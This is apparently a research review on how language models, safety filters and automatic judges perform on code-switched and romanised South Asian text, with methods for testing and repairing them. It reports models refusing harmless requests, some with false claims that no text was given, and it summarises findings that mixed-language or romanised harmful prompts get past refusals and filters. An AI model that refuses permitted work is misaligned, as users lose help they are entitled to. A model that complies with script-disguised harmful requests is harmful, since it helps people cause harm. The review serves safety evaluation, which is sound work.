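Between the first row and the last, refusals fell by nearly 12 points. Off-topic replies account for about three fifths of that drop, and compliant replies account for the rest. The exact split is uncertain because people found these two kinds of reply the hardest to tell apart. Two human raters disagreed on 24 of 180 sampled replies, and 21 of those disagreements were over this distinction.

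Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poor comprehension doesn't explain the failures, since several models that did well on comprehension tests were among the most likely to comply. One model, SALMoNN, complied less often when languages were mixed, with 10.7% of requests in two non-English languages compared with 24.8% in one language. Some of the rise in the table could come from the absence of English rather than from mixing, because the first row includes English, in which models usually complied least, and the last row excludes it.

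Confused replies can be common enough to distort a safety test. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports that about 30% of the base Tiny Aya Global model's replies to mixed-language harmful prompts were "confused". The share was 44% to 45% for versions with additional training in English. If a test's only categories were "refused" and "complied", each confused reply would have to be counted as one or the other, and that choice could greatly change the measured level of safety.

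### A study with the opposite result

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) reported in *IndicJR* that attacks worked less often when written in romanised text than in native script. Averaged over 12 models and 12 South Asian languages, the "jailbreak success rate" was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in a mixed form. This seems at first to contradict the Bengali results.

The two studies measured different things. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri took harmless tasks based on Wikipedia passages and wrapped them in language typical of attacks, such as pressure to ignore earlier instructions. The model had to state in a fixed data format whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and a decision to comply counted as a successful attack. The fall in attack success from 75.5% to 41.6% therefore means that models agreed to do fewer harmless tasks, which could reflect greater caution or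 more confusion. The scoring also treated any reply in an invalid format as an abstention, so a model that produced garbled output on romanised text would look safer.

Without the required format, nearly every model carried out nearly all of the wrapped tasks, which is appropriate because the tasks were harmless. The researchers also tested a set of harmful requests but did not break down the results by written form. They mention one harmful request in Odia that several models answered in native script but often refused in Latin letters. This is a real example of written form affecting refusals, but it is the only one they give. Their mixed form alternates lines in native script with romanised lines of the same language, so it isn't code-switching.

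Romanisation lowered the rate by 64 points for Gemma 2 9B, but by only 9 for GPT-4o and less than 2 for Qwen 1.5 7B. The Bengali study is better evidence on harmful compliance because its requests were actually harmful. It found that harmful compliance fell only in the two models that seemed not to understand romanised text.

### Filters for more languages

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on safety examples in English and ten Indian languages, most of them machine translations. Its average F1 score for judging prompts was 0.88, and its scores for English and the other languages differed by only about 0.01. On six related languages missing from its training data, including Nepali and Sanskrit, it scored between 0.75 and 0.84. These scores are broken down by language but not by written form, so they could lead an operator to overestimate how well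 the filter handles these languages. When Kabir and colleagues changed the script, the filter's misses on Bengali doubled.

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived safety rules from 17 regional AI laws and policy documents, in 13 language settings. They generated test cases directly in each language to avoid translation, then trained a filter, BabelGuard, in two sizes. None of the 13 settings includes a South Asian language.

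They also tested BabelGuard and other filters on CSRT, an earlier set of code-switched requests for testing safeguards. Both sizes of BabelGuard scored an F1 of 0.81, the same as PolyGuard. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.61 and Qwen3Guard 8B, from Alibaba, scored 0.56, although it had reached 0.85 on the prompts of another multilingual test. If every request in CSRT is harmful, as is usual in such sets, there can be no false alarms, and the F1 score depends only on the share $c$ of requests that the filter catches:

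$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1 + c}$$

The best filters, which scored 0.81, would then have caught 68% of the requests, and a filter that scored 0.56 would have caught 39%.

Some filters that did well on the code-switched set also flagged harmless requests. PolyGuard flagged 22% of the simplest harmless requests in BabelSafe, and Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 3%. The larger BabelGuard flagged 6% of these, but 19% of more carefully worded harmless requests that mention dangerous subjects for a legitimate purpose.

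### Blocking harmless messages

Harmful requests are usually a small share of a service's traffic, so a modest false-alarm rate can affect far more people than the attacks do. Let $\pi$ be the share of messages that are harmful, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless messages that it flags. The share of blocked messages that are actually harmful is

$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1 - \pi) f}$$

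Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages and, purely for illustration, one in 1,000 is harmful. At the rates from the Bengali test, Llama Guard 3 would catch 43 of the 100 harmful messages and block about 1,000 harmless ones if everyone typed in Bengali script. If everyone typed in Latin letters, it would catch 48 and block nearly 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 400 blocked messages would be harmful.

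Many of those 20,000 would probably be everyday questions. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 138 of the 698 harmless romanised prompts. All but 122 of the 698 were customer complaints, so at least 16 or so of the flagged prompts came from people asking for help with a product, and the real number was probably higher.

Developers' own claims about false alarms need checking too. Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard flagged 0.00% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set designed to expose needless refusals. But their percentages fit a set of 449 harmful prompts and one harmless one, whereas XSTest has 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The filter flagged about 263 of the 450. If they used the standard set, at least 63 of those flagged prompts were harmless, a false-alarm rate of 25% or more. Kabir and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 10.6% on Bengali script, where most of the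 harmless prompts were simple complaints.

Models can refuse harmless requests even without a safety filter. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 Indian languages and found that some refused harmless prompts too often in scripts that are rare in training data. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's earlier study, GPT-4o refused 65% of plain harmless tasks and Llama 3.3 70B refused 92% when they had to return a formal decision to comply or refuse. Neither model refused any when it could answer freely. A developer who adds such a decision step to make a system safer may cause it to refuse most harmless requests.

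Annotators found that some of the needless refusals were false claims that the user had provided no text. Others were in English, although the prompt was in an Indian language. A user who gets one of these replies cannot tell that the system mistook an ordinary request for a dangerous one, and rewording the request may not help.

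## Repairing the loss: prompts, normalisation, routing and training

An operator can add an instruction to a prompt in minutes, at almost no cost. Converting messages to another script or language adds a step to the system, and training on mixed text takes data and computing power. Each of these repairs has helped some models, but several have made other models worse or caused them to miss more emergencies.

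### Telling the model that the input is mixed

Mohamed and colleagues repeated their tests on English text with foreign nouns, this time adding an instruction before each item. They told the model that it was an expert in code-switched text, named the two languages, and asked for the best answer. The table gives the scores for text with Chinese nouns.

| Model | English, no instruction | Mixed, no instruction | Mixed, with instruction |
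|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54% | 50% | 32% |
| Llama 8B | 59% | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 70B | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| Allam 7B | 58% | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 56% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 61% | 57% | 59% |
| Qwen 72B | 69% | 65% | 72% |

The instruction helped every Qwen model and harmed every Llama model, and the same was true with Arabic, German and French nouns. Model size made no consistent difference, since the instruction helped one of the two largest models and harmed the other.

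Changes this large may have little to do with mixed language. With the instruction, Qwen 72B scored higher on mixed questions than it had on English ones, so the instruction must have done more than undo the harm from mixing. Llama 3B fell almost to chance, which suggests trouble with the answer format. The instruction also specified that format (a letter in two of the tests and 0, 1 or 2 in the third), which may have suited some models better than others. Testing a similar instruction on plain English questions would have shown how much of the effect was specific to mixing, but Mohamed and colleagues report no such test.

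Prompts that specify the language of the reply have equally unpredictable effects. Oh and colleagues gave five models a rule to answer in the language that supplies the grammar of the question, then added four worked examples. The table shows how often each model replied in English to English questions with Korean nouns. The starting rates are up to 3.5 points higher than in the paper's main comparison.

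| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |
| Exaone 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |

The rule nearly solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro but made three of the other four models worse. Asking the models to choose a language before answering didn't reliably help either, and most did substantially worse on these questions. Over 92% of the replies were in the language the model had chosen, so the mistake was choosing the wrong language. All five models did nearly perfectly when the prompt named the language, so an operator who knows which language a user wants should name it rather than give the model a rule for working it out.

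Worked examples can cause other errors. In *5-Dialects-BN*, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate sentences in regional Bengali dialects into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding 36 examples to the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 42.5 to 33.2. In 5.9% of cases, the model replaced a correct translation with a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. This happened to at most 0.4% of the other models' translations.

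A prompt can also close the gap between scripts by lowering the higher score. When Jawad and colleagues asked for eight steps of written reasoning, five of the seven models scored higher on romanised text than on Bengali script. Gemini 3 Flash's BLEU score on Bengali script fell from 46.4 without the reasoning steps to 38.2 with them, while its score on romanised text barely changed, from 40.1 to 39.7. Some of the fall on Bengali script reflects freer wording, which lowers BLEU even when the meaning is right.

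An instruction is still worth trying first because it is easy to add. The operator needs to test it on the exact model in use, in every written form, and again whenever the model changes.

### Converting the message first

*Script Gap* used GPT-4o to convert romanised health messages to native script and, separately, to translate them into English. GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B then sorted the converted messages by urgency. The scores are weighted F1.

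| Message given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Romanised, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanised, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Native script, unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |

Converting the messages to native script raised GPT-4o's score by 4.2 points and Qwen3-80B's by 7.5, which closed the gap with messages originally written in native script. GPT-4o even scored higher on the converted messages than on the native-script ones. That is possible because different people wrote the two sets, and GPT-4o may also have corrected spelling during conversion.

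Translation into English did nearly as well, trailing conversion by 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Qwen3-80B. These differences could be due to chance. The last two rows of the table are better evidence that translation loses something. Translating messages already in native script lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.6 points and Qwen3-80B's by 3.1.

Translation into English has to resolve ambiguities that conversion to native script can preserve. "Kal" can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", so an English translator has to choose one, while conversion to Devanagari keeps the single word "कल", which the model can interpret from context. Conversion also carries a risk, because one romanised spelling can stand for several words. People may type "kam" for either "कम" ("less") or "काम" ("work"), and a wrong choice could turn "the pain is less" into nonsense.

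In messages that mix languages, a converter may also remove familiar English spellings, for example by turning "payment" into "पेमेंट". Mazumder and colleagues found that English content words helped models answer questions in Indian languages, so a converter should probably leave those words in Latin script. *Script Gap* doesn't report separate conversion results for mixed messages.

Jawad and colleagues found no benefit from conversion when they used fixed rules instead of a language model. They romanised the Bengali dialect sentences by a standard scheme, then reversed the scheme to restore the original script. The restored text had a character error rate of 14 to 21%. Gemini 3 Flash translated it slightly worse than the romanised text, scoring 55.6 against 57.8 on a measure of overlapping characters and words. It scored 62.1 with the original script.

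They conclude that romanisation destroys information irreversibly, but the experiment shows only that their rules couldn't recover it. A reader or a good language model can often use the rest of the sentence to work out which word "kam" stands for, but a fixed letter-by-letter rule can't. Dialects may also be harder to restore than the standard language, because converters have been trained on fewer of their words. GPT-4o's success with health messages doesn't guarantee similar results on dialects.

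Even a capable model can add errors when it cleans up text. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) tested systems that correct informal spelling, on a scale where 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than leaving the text alone, and a negative score is worse. On mixed Indonesian and English, GPT-4o scored 56.6, while a simple program that replaces each word with its most common correction scored 61.2. On Korean, GPT-4o scored −12.2. It beat the simple program on German and Spanish, so the best tool depends on the language.

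Operators could also use a dedicated converter. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) presents 2.7 million pairs of romanised and native-script text for training one, and the converter trained on them outperformed strong baselines, especially on noisy and mixed text. A small converter would cost less per message than GPT-4o. But more accurate spelling doesn't always lead to better answers, so operators would still have to test the whole system.

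Gupta and colleagues recommend the opposite, converting text in other scripts to Latin letters, on the grounds that tokenisers split those scripts into fragments. They rely on a 2024 study of older models, which also tried giving the model both the original and the romanised text. However, Jawad and colleagues found that all seven models they tested translated Bengali script better than romanised text when prompted without examples or reasoning steps. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration, describes evidence that models partly romanise text internally and represent the same concepts in either script. If so, a separate romanisation step may add little. But a shared internal representation evidently doesn't ensure the same answer, because models gave romanised health messages different labels even when they seemed to understand them.

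Converting input to native script makes sense where many users romanise and the operator has a good converter for their language. The overall score isn't enough to judge conversion by, because *Script Gap* doesn't include the recall of emergencies in its conversion results. A related experiment in the same study shows why emergency recall matters.

### Sending only uncertain messages to a second pass

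*Script Gap* proposes a form of selective routing with two passes. In the first pass, GPT-4o labels the message as written. One user asked in romanised Hindi for advice on the eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". GPT-4o identified this as a general question about pregnancy, but classed it as too vague and labelled it "insufficient information".

The system accepts "emergency" and "non-emergency" labels as final, but sends messages labelled "insufficient information" to a second pass. In this pass, the model follows a script-aware prompt to rewrite the message in clean native script, reason about it step by step, and choose a label. For this message, the model would write out abbreviations such as "krna" as "करना" ("to do"). If the second pass works, the model identifies the message as an ordinary request for advice with no symptoms and labels it "non-emergency".

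The researchers also tried the script-aware prompt on every message, without the first pass. The table gives the results for romanised messages.

| Model and method | Weighted F1 | Emergencies found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first pass only | 75.9 | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o, script-aware prompt for every message | 77.7 | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, selective routing | 82.5 | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, first pass only | 70.5 | 63.9% |
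| Qwen3-80B, script-aware prompt for every message | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, selective routing | 76.4 | 71.5% |

Using the script-aware prompt on every message raised GPT-4o's overall F1 score but lowered its recall of emergencies by 12.6 percentage points, so an operator who looked only at F1 would have adopted a more dangerous system. GPT-4o's recall of emergencies in romanised messages fell in five of the six languages, with the largest drop in Kannada, from 61.2% to 40.3%. Qwen3-80B's recall rose slightly overall but fell in Punjabi and Kannada.

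The script-aware prompt combines rewriting and reasoning, so the results can't show which one caused the harm. Reasoning alone seems an unlikely cause. In an earlier trial of prompts on 500 messages, GPT-4o found 60% of emergencies when it wrote out its reasoning and 61% when it didn't. Perhaps rewriting removes signs of urgency, or the combination makes the model more cautious about choosing "emergency".

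Selective routing avoids this harm by design. It never reconsiders a message that the first pass labelled "emergency", so it can only add to the emergencies found. If $R_1$ is the share of emergencies that the first pass finds, $m$ is the share it labels "insufficient information", and $r$ is the share of those that the second pass recognises, the new recall is

$$R = R_1 + m\,r$$

For GPT-4o, $m\,r$ is 5.0 points. Averaged over four models, the first pass labelled 19.4% of romanised emergencies "insufficient information". If GPT-4o's share was similar, the second pass recognised only about a quarter of the emergencies it received. Gains in individual languages can come from very few messages. GPT-4o's recall in romanised Nepali rose from 65.9% to 75.6%, but these percentages are consistent with a total of 41 emergencies, so the gain would be only four messages.

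The second pass can't correct the first pass's confident mistakes. It never receives the emergencies that the first pass labelled "non-emergency", which averaged 15.3% of romanised emergencies across the four models. A model with that error rate would still miss 15.3% of them even if the second pass recognised every emergency it received. The share for native-script emergencies was 21.2%, so the problem isn't limited to romanised text. False alarms also remain, because the system accepts every "emergency" label from the first pass.

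The rule works partly because "insufficient information" was the right label for only 2.4% of messages in this dataset, while GPT-4o's first pass sent 24% to the second. About nine in ten of the rerouted messages must therefore have had a different correct label. A service that receives many truly vague messages would probably gain less, and the second pass might give some of them a wrong label. The researchers also designed the rule after studying errors on the same messages, so the gains could be smaller on new ones. They didn't test a second pass without the script-aware prompt, which would show how much of the benefit comes just from asking twice.

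Routing saves less computation than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, routing cuts output tokens by 76% for GPT-4o and 85% for Qwen3-80B, compared with using the script-aware prompt on every message. These figures appear to be the shares of messages that skip the second pass. The published token counts fall from 329,000 to 249,000 for GPT-4o (24%) and from 668,000 to 319,000 for Qwen3-80B (52%).

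Selective routing is the most convincing of these repairs for triage, because it improved the overall score and the recall of emergencies in both models. It suits tasks where the model has a label for "unsure" and often uses it wrongly. It wouldn't help with a task such as looking up a payment unless the operator found another sign of uncertainty.

### Training on mixed text

Mohamed and colleagues also trained Llama 8B on mixed text. They took English passages of more than 70 words from TED talk transcripts, and their translations into Arabic, Chinese, French and German. Claude inserted nouns from each translation into the English, which produced about 14,600 training examples. In each example, Llama received the English text and a translation and had to write the mixed version.

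This training raised Llama 8B's scores on mixed questions by 3 to 4 points. Arabic nouns had lowered its score by 11 points and French nouns by 7, so the training recovered roughly two fifths of the loss. The model had practised writing mixed text rather than answering questions, which suggests that some of the skill transferred to answering them. But Claude used the same method to make the training and test sentences, so the model may have learned that particular style of noun replacement. Training on the same translations without mixing them would show whether the mixing mattered.

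Jawad and colleagues trained four small open models directly on their tasks, with only 160 examples per dialect. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's existing weights $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction from two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here $r$ is the width of the narrow matrices and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $r = 16$, correcting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

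Training raised Mistral 7B's BLEU score on Bengali script from 16.2 to 73.6, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.4 without it. The difference probably exaggerates how much better Mistral's translations were. After training, 58% of the translations matched the reference word for word, so the models had evidently learned the references' phrasing. On COMET, a measure that depends less on exact wording, Mistral scored 90.0 and Gemini 86.7.

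The published scores for romanised text after training are doubtful. All four models score exactly 12.0 BLEU points lower on romanised text than on Bengali script. In the tests with worked examples in the prompt, where models judge whether a sentence is subjective, all seven score exactly 2.0 points lower on romanised text. Separate measurements would almost never produce identical gaps, so these numbers can't show how much of the loss remains. The method also needs a separate set of corrections for each task and script, and a deployed system would have to choose the right set for every message.

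Preference training teaches a model which of two answers is better. Oh and colleagues used 1,079 mixed questions, each with one answer in the expected language and one in the wrong language. Their method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_0$ gives its probability before training, $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

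After this training, Olmo 3.1 replied in English to 66.3% of English questions with Korean nouns, up from 57.4%. With Chinese nouns, which weren't in the training data, the rate rose from 32.5% to 49.1%. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures.) The share of replies in the right language rose from 77.8% to 84.0% when a Korean instruction came with an English text, but fell from 47.9% to 43.8% when an English instruction came with a Korean text. The training rewarded answers in the language of the question's grammar, which may not be enough to teach a model to recognise when a task calls for the other language.

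Oh and colleagues also found that words or letters from unrelated languages appeared more often in models with preference or reinforcement training than in their base versions. They don't report whether the new training made this more common, so an operator would need to check. *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (2026) applies the same method to speech and gives examples in which three families of models learned to keep both languages in a transcript rather than translate one.

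Developers can also mix languages earlier, during pre-training. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. Some models started with text that switched languages between words, moved on to text that switched between sentences, and finished with text in one language at a time. On a standard set of language tests, these models outperformed models trained without mixed text. They also represented texts with the same meaning in different languages more similarly, especially when the languages used different scripts, and the effect lasted through the final stage. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports similar improvements from adding more synthetic mixed text, including for languages with little training data.

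These two studies mainly provide evidence that mixed text improves general multilingual ability. That could still help people who mix languages, since much of the loss on mixed questions comes from weak knowledge of the non-English language. But only a model's developer can make this change, and nobody has shown how well results from such small models predict results in a leading one.

### The risk of unnatural training examples

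Most of this training relies on synthetic text, and Sheth and colleagues report that people find only 60 to 65% of it acceptable. Training on the rest could teach a model patterns that bilingual people don't use. Models trained on large collections of real mixed writing, such as the Hindi-English model HingBERT, have done better than general multilingual models, but few language pairs have such collections.

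Gupta and colleagues recommend generating a large set of examples, filtering it, and training only on the best. They cite a study in which a smaller, filtered set worked significantly better than the full one. The filter can check that examples use the right languages and contain no implausible wording or toxic content. Filtering by a model's own accuracy would tend to remove the more natural examples, since in the study by Winata and colleagues, models did slightly better on the questions that native speakers found less natural. Gupta and colleagues also advise keeping the instructions in one language and mixing only the content, so that the model doesn't misunderstand the task.

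Training for one language mixture can weaken other abilities. Sheth and colleagues describe a speech recogniser that improved on mixed Yoruba and English but got worse at English. They also warn that fine-tuned models often do poorly on language pairs outside their training data. Training is worthwhile for an operator with a large, stable group of users, real examples of their messages, and control over the model's weights. The same applies to more specialised changes, such as adding words to a tokeniser's vocabulary or training a safety filter on several written forms. An operator without those resources will usually do better starting with a tested prompt or selective routing.

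| Repair | Models tested | Benefit | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that the input is mixed | Eight open models, 3B to 72B | Up to 7 points (Qwen 72B) | A few extra tokens | Losses of up to 18 points (Llama 3B) |
| Giving a rule for the reply language | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and three open models | English replies up from 21.7% to 96.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) | A few extra tokens | Down from 75.2% to 26.0% (Qwen 2.5) |
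| Translating romanised messages into English | GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B | 3.0 and 6.6 points of F1 | One extra model call per message | Can lose meaning; lowered scores on native-script messages |
| Converting romanised messages to native script | GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B | 4.2 and 7.5 points of F1 | One extra model call per message | Can choose the wrong word; effect on emergencies unreported |
| Script-aware prompt for every message | GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B | 1.8 and 6.6 points of F1 | Longer output for every message | GPT-4o found 12.6 points fewer emergencies |
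| Selective routing | GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B | 6.6 and 5.9 points of F1; 5.0 and 7.6 points more emergencies found | Second call for 24% and 16% of messages | Confident errors remain |
| Training to write mixed text | Llama 8B | 3 to 4 points | 14,600 synthetic examples and full training | May teach an artificial style |
| Training on 160 examples per dialect | Four open models, 4B to 8B | Large gains on Bengali script; romanised figures doubtful | Hand-checked examples and light training | Separate corrections for each task and script |
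| Preference training on reply language | Olmo 3.1 32B | 9 points with Korean nouns, 17 with Chinese | 1,079 pairs of answers and training | 4 points worse for English instructions with Korean text |

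## Testing before release and monitoring in use

Telling a model that its input was mixed raised some models' scores and lowered others'. A prompt that improved GPT-4o's overall triage score also made it miss more emergencies. An operator therefore can't predict from published results how a particular system will perform for its own users. The operator has to test the system before release in every written form that people use, and keep checking it afterwards, because providers replace their models and users who get poor answers may stop writing rather than complain.

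### Building a paired test

The test starts with messages that people have sent. *Script Gap* sampled from about 133,000 conversations after removing identifying details, and stratified the sample to cover every language and a range of message lengths. Stratifying gives small groups enough messages to score, but the operator then has to weight each group's score by its real share of messages to get a realistic average.

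Each message then needs a version in every other form that users type. For a Hindi service, that means at least native script, romanised Hindi and Hindi mixed with English. An English version helps to show how much of any drop in performance comes from Hindi itself rather than from mixing. Starting from only one form would bias the test, because the originals keep their abbreviations and typing errors while the rewritten versions tend to lose them. The operator can spread this bias more evenly between the two scripts by rewriting some romanised messages in native script and some native-script messages in Latin letters.

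Rewriting must also preserve the flaws of the original. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) used a language model to translate pairs of answers, one better than the other, and told it to keep every factual and formatting error. If the model had corrected the weaker answer, the label marking the better one might have become wrong. Software then checked the translations for missing text, severe shortening and changes in the count of numbers, and flagged 19 of the 419 items. An operator could also compare the values of the numbers, which would catch a message that changed the eighth month of pregnancy to the sixth.

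Software can't judge whether a rewritten message still means the same thing or whether anyone would type it, so native speakers have to check. Two of them should rate some of the same items, since a label that people can't agree on is a poor test of a model. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Das and colleagues had bilingual raters judge the naturalness of their romanised test items. Kappa averaged 0.615 and was generally lower for more heavily mixed text.

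In *Script Gap*, a second person independently labelled 200 of the health messages. The two labels matched for 87.9% of native-script messages and 87.1% of romanised ones, so people found the romanised messages about as easy to triage. This suggests that the models' extra errors on romanised messages don't arise because the messages are impossible to interpret. The figures for individual languages are much less certain. Each is based on 16 or 17 messages per script, so one disagreement changes the result by about six points.

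If the checkers reject one version of an item, the operator has to repair that version or drop the item in every form, so that all forms contain the same questions. Han and colleagues followed this rule in their 61-language benchmark, removing an item from every language if one translation failed.

The operator then runs every version through the complete system and scores each written form separately. Running the language model alone as well helps locate failures, because a refusal could come from the model or from the safety filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends this for safety tests in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Gupta and colleagues suggest splitting the scores further, by how often the writer switches language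 and whether any switch falls inside a word.

The test report should give the worst group's score beside the average, since an average can hide poor results for a small group. But the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If a system is right 80% of the time for each of 12 groups, and the test has 100 items per group, the lowest of the 12 scores will still be 73% or 74% on average. Before concluding that a group gets worse service, the operator should test that group again on new items.

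### Two kinds of flip rate

A system can get the same score in two written forms and still give many individual messages different labels. If $y_i^{a}$ and $y_i^{b}$ are its labels for item $i$ in forms $a$ and $b$, the flip rate over written form is

$$\mathrm{Flip}_{\text{form}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i^{a} \neq y_i^{b}\,\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't.

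*Script Gap* uses the same term for a different measurement. It leaves the message unchanged and varies the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. A message counts as flipped if the model doesn't give it the same label at every temperature $t$ in a set $T$:

$$\mathrm{Flip}_{\text{temp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\left|\{y_i(t) : t \in T\}\right| > 1\,\right]$$

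When the researchers ran Qwen3-32B at five temperatures from 0 to 1, its labels flipped more often for romanised messages than for native-script ones. For the real messages, the researchers left out the label "insufficient information", so the result doesn't cover the error that romanisation increased most.

The sizes of the two rates can't be compared directly because one is based on two runs and the other on five. A model that gives each message its usual label 95% of the time and another label 5% of the time, whatever the temperature, will label 9.5% of messages inconsistently over two runs and 22.6% over five.

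A high flip rate over temperature means that the model does not strongly favor one label for many messages. If the flip rate is high over written form, the labels may depend on script or spelling, but some of those flips will be random. An operator can estimate how many by running each message twice without changing it. If 6% of labels change between identical runs and 13% change between scripts, randomness could account for nearly half of the changes between scripts.

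Neither measure shows whether the labels are right. A program that labelled every message "non-emergency" would have a flip rate of zero.

### How many pairs a test needs

McNemar's test checks whether changes for the worse outnumber changes for the better by more than chance would explain. In the Bengali safety test by Kabir and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 2,049 prompts in Bengali script and again in Latin letters. The change of script turned 9.9% of its labels from right to wrong and 3.1% from wrong to right. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

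| | Right in Latin letters | Wrong in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Right in Bengali script | 871 | 203 |
| Wrong in Bengali script | 64 | 911 |

The 1,782 items that stayed right or stayed wrong provide no evidence about which form is harder. If script made no difference, the other 267 should split about evenly. With $b$ for the changes to wrong and $c$ for the changes to right, the statistic is

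$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(203 - 64 - 1)^2}{203 + 64} = \frac{138^2}{267} \approx 71$$

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20, so a value of 71 is very strong evidence of a difference. For Gemma 4, the shares were 3.1% and 2.4%, which gives a statistic of about 1.7. Gemma 4 may still treat the two scripts differently, since the test may have been too small to detect such a slight gap.

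A standard approximation gives the number of pairs needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% threshold,

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(p_b + p_c)}{(p_b - p_c)^2}$$

where $p_b$ and $p_c$ are the shares of items that change to wrong and to right. The table assumes that 13% of items change in one direction or the other, as they did for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Gap in accuracy | Pairs needed |
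|---|---|
| 6.8 points | 220 |
| 5 points | 410 |
| 3 points | 1,130 |
| 2 points | 2,550 |
| 1 point | 10,200 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed. Gemma 4 changed fewer labels, which reduces the number needed, but confirming its gap of 0.7 points would still take about 8,800 pairs. These numbers apply to each group the operator wants to test, and they count only relevant items. Detecting a five-point fall in the share of emergencies found would therefore take about 410 emergencies, however many routine messages the test contains.

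Pairing greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. To detect Claude Haiku 4.5's gap, an operator would need about 845 prompts per script if the prompts differed between scripts, compared with 220 pairs. Small paired tests can still miss the gap. With 100 pairs and the same rates, about 10 items would change from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. An exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers, gives a probability of 0.09 for a split at least that uneven, so an operator might wrongly conclude that there was no gap.

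### Automatic judges on mixed text

A program can easily score labels such as "emergency", but not free-text answers. Many researchers therefore use another language model to judge those answers, and that model may also be less reliable on mixed-language text.

Yin tested this with 419 instructions, each paired with a better and a worse answer. Four models had to pick the better answer in English, in Chinese, and in a mixture of the two. The last column gives the share of choices that changed between the English and mixed versions.

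| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Changed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 10.7% |

All four judges were less accurate on mixed text than on English, but on average they were about as accurate on mixed text as on Chinese. As with question answering, most of the loss seems to come from using a language other than English rather than from mixing languages. When Yin showed the judges the same answer in both languages, they usually called it a tie, and otherwise picked the Chinese version more often than the English one.

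Part of the instability is unrelated to language. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 13.6% of its choices when Yin swapped the order of two English answers, slightly more than when the text was changed to mixed language. But random instability alone wouldn't lower accuracy in every judge. Yin's significance tests support a real decline, though they somewhat overstate the certainty because they count both orders of each item as separate evidence.

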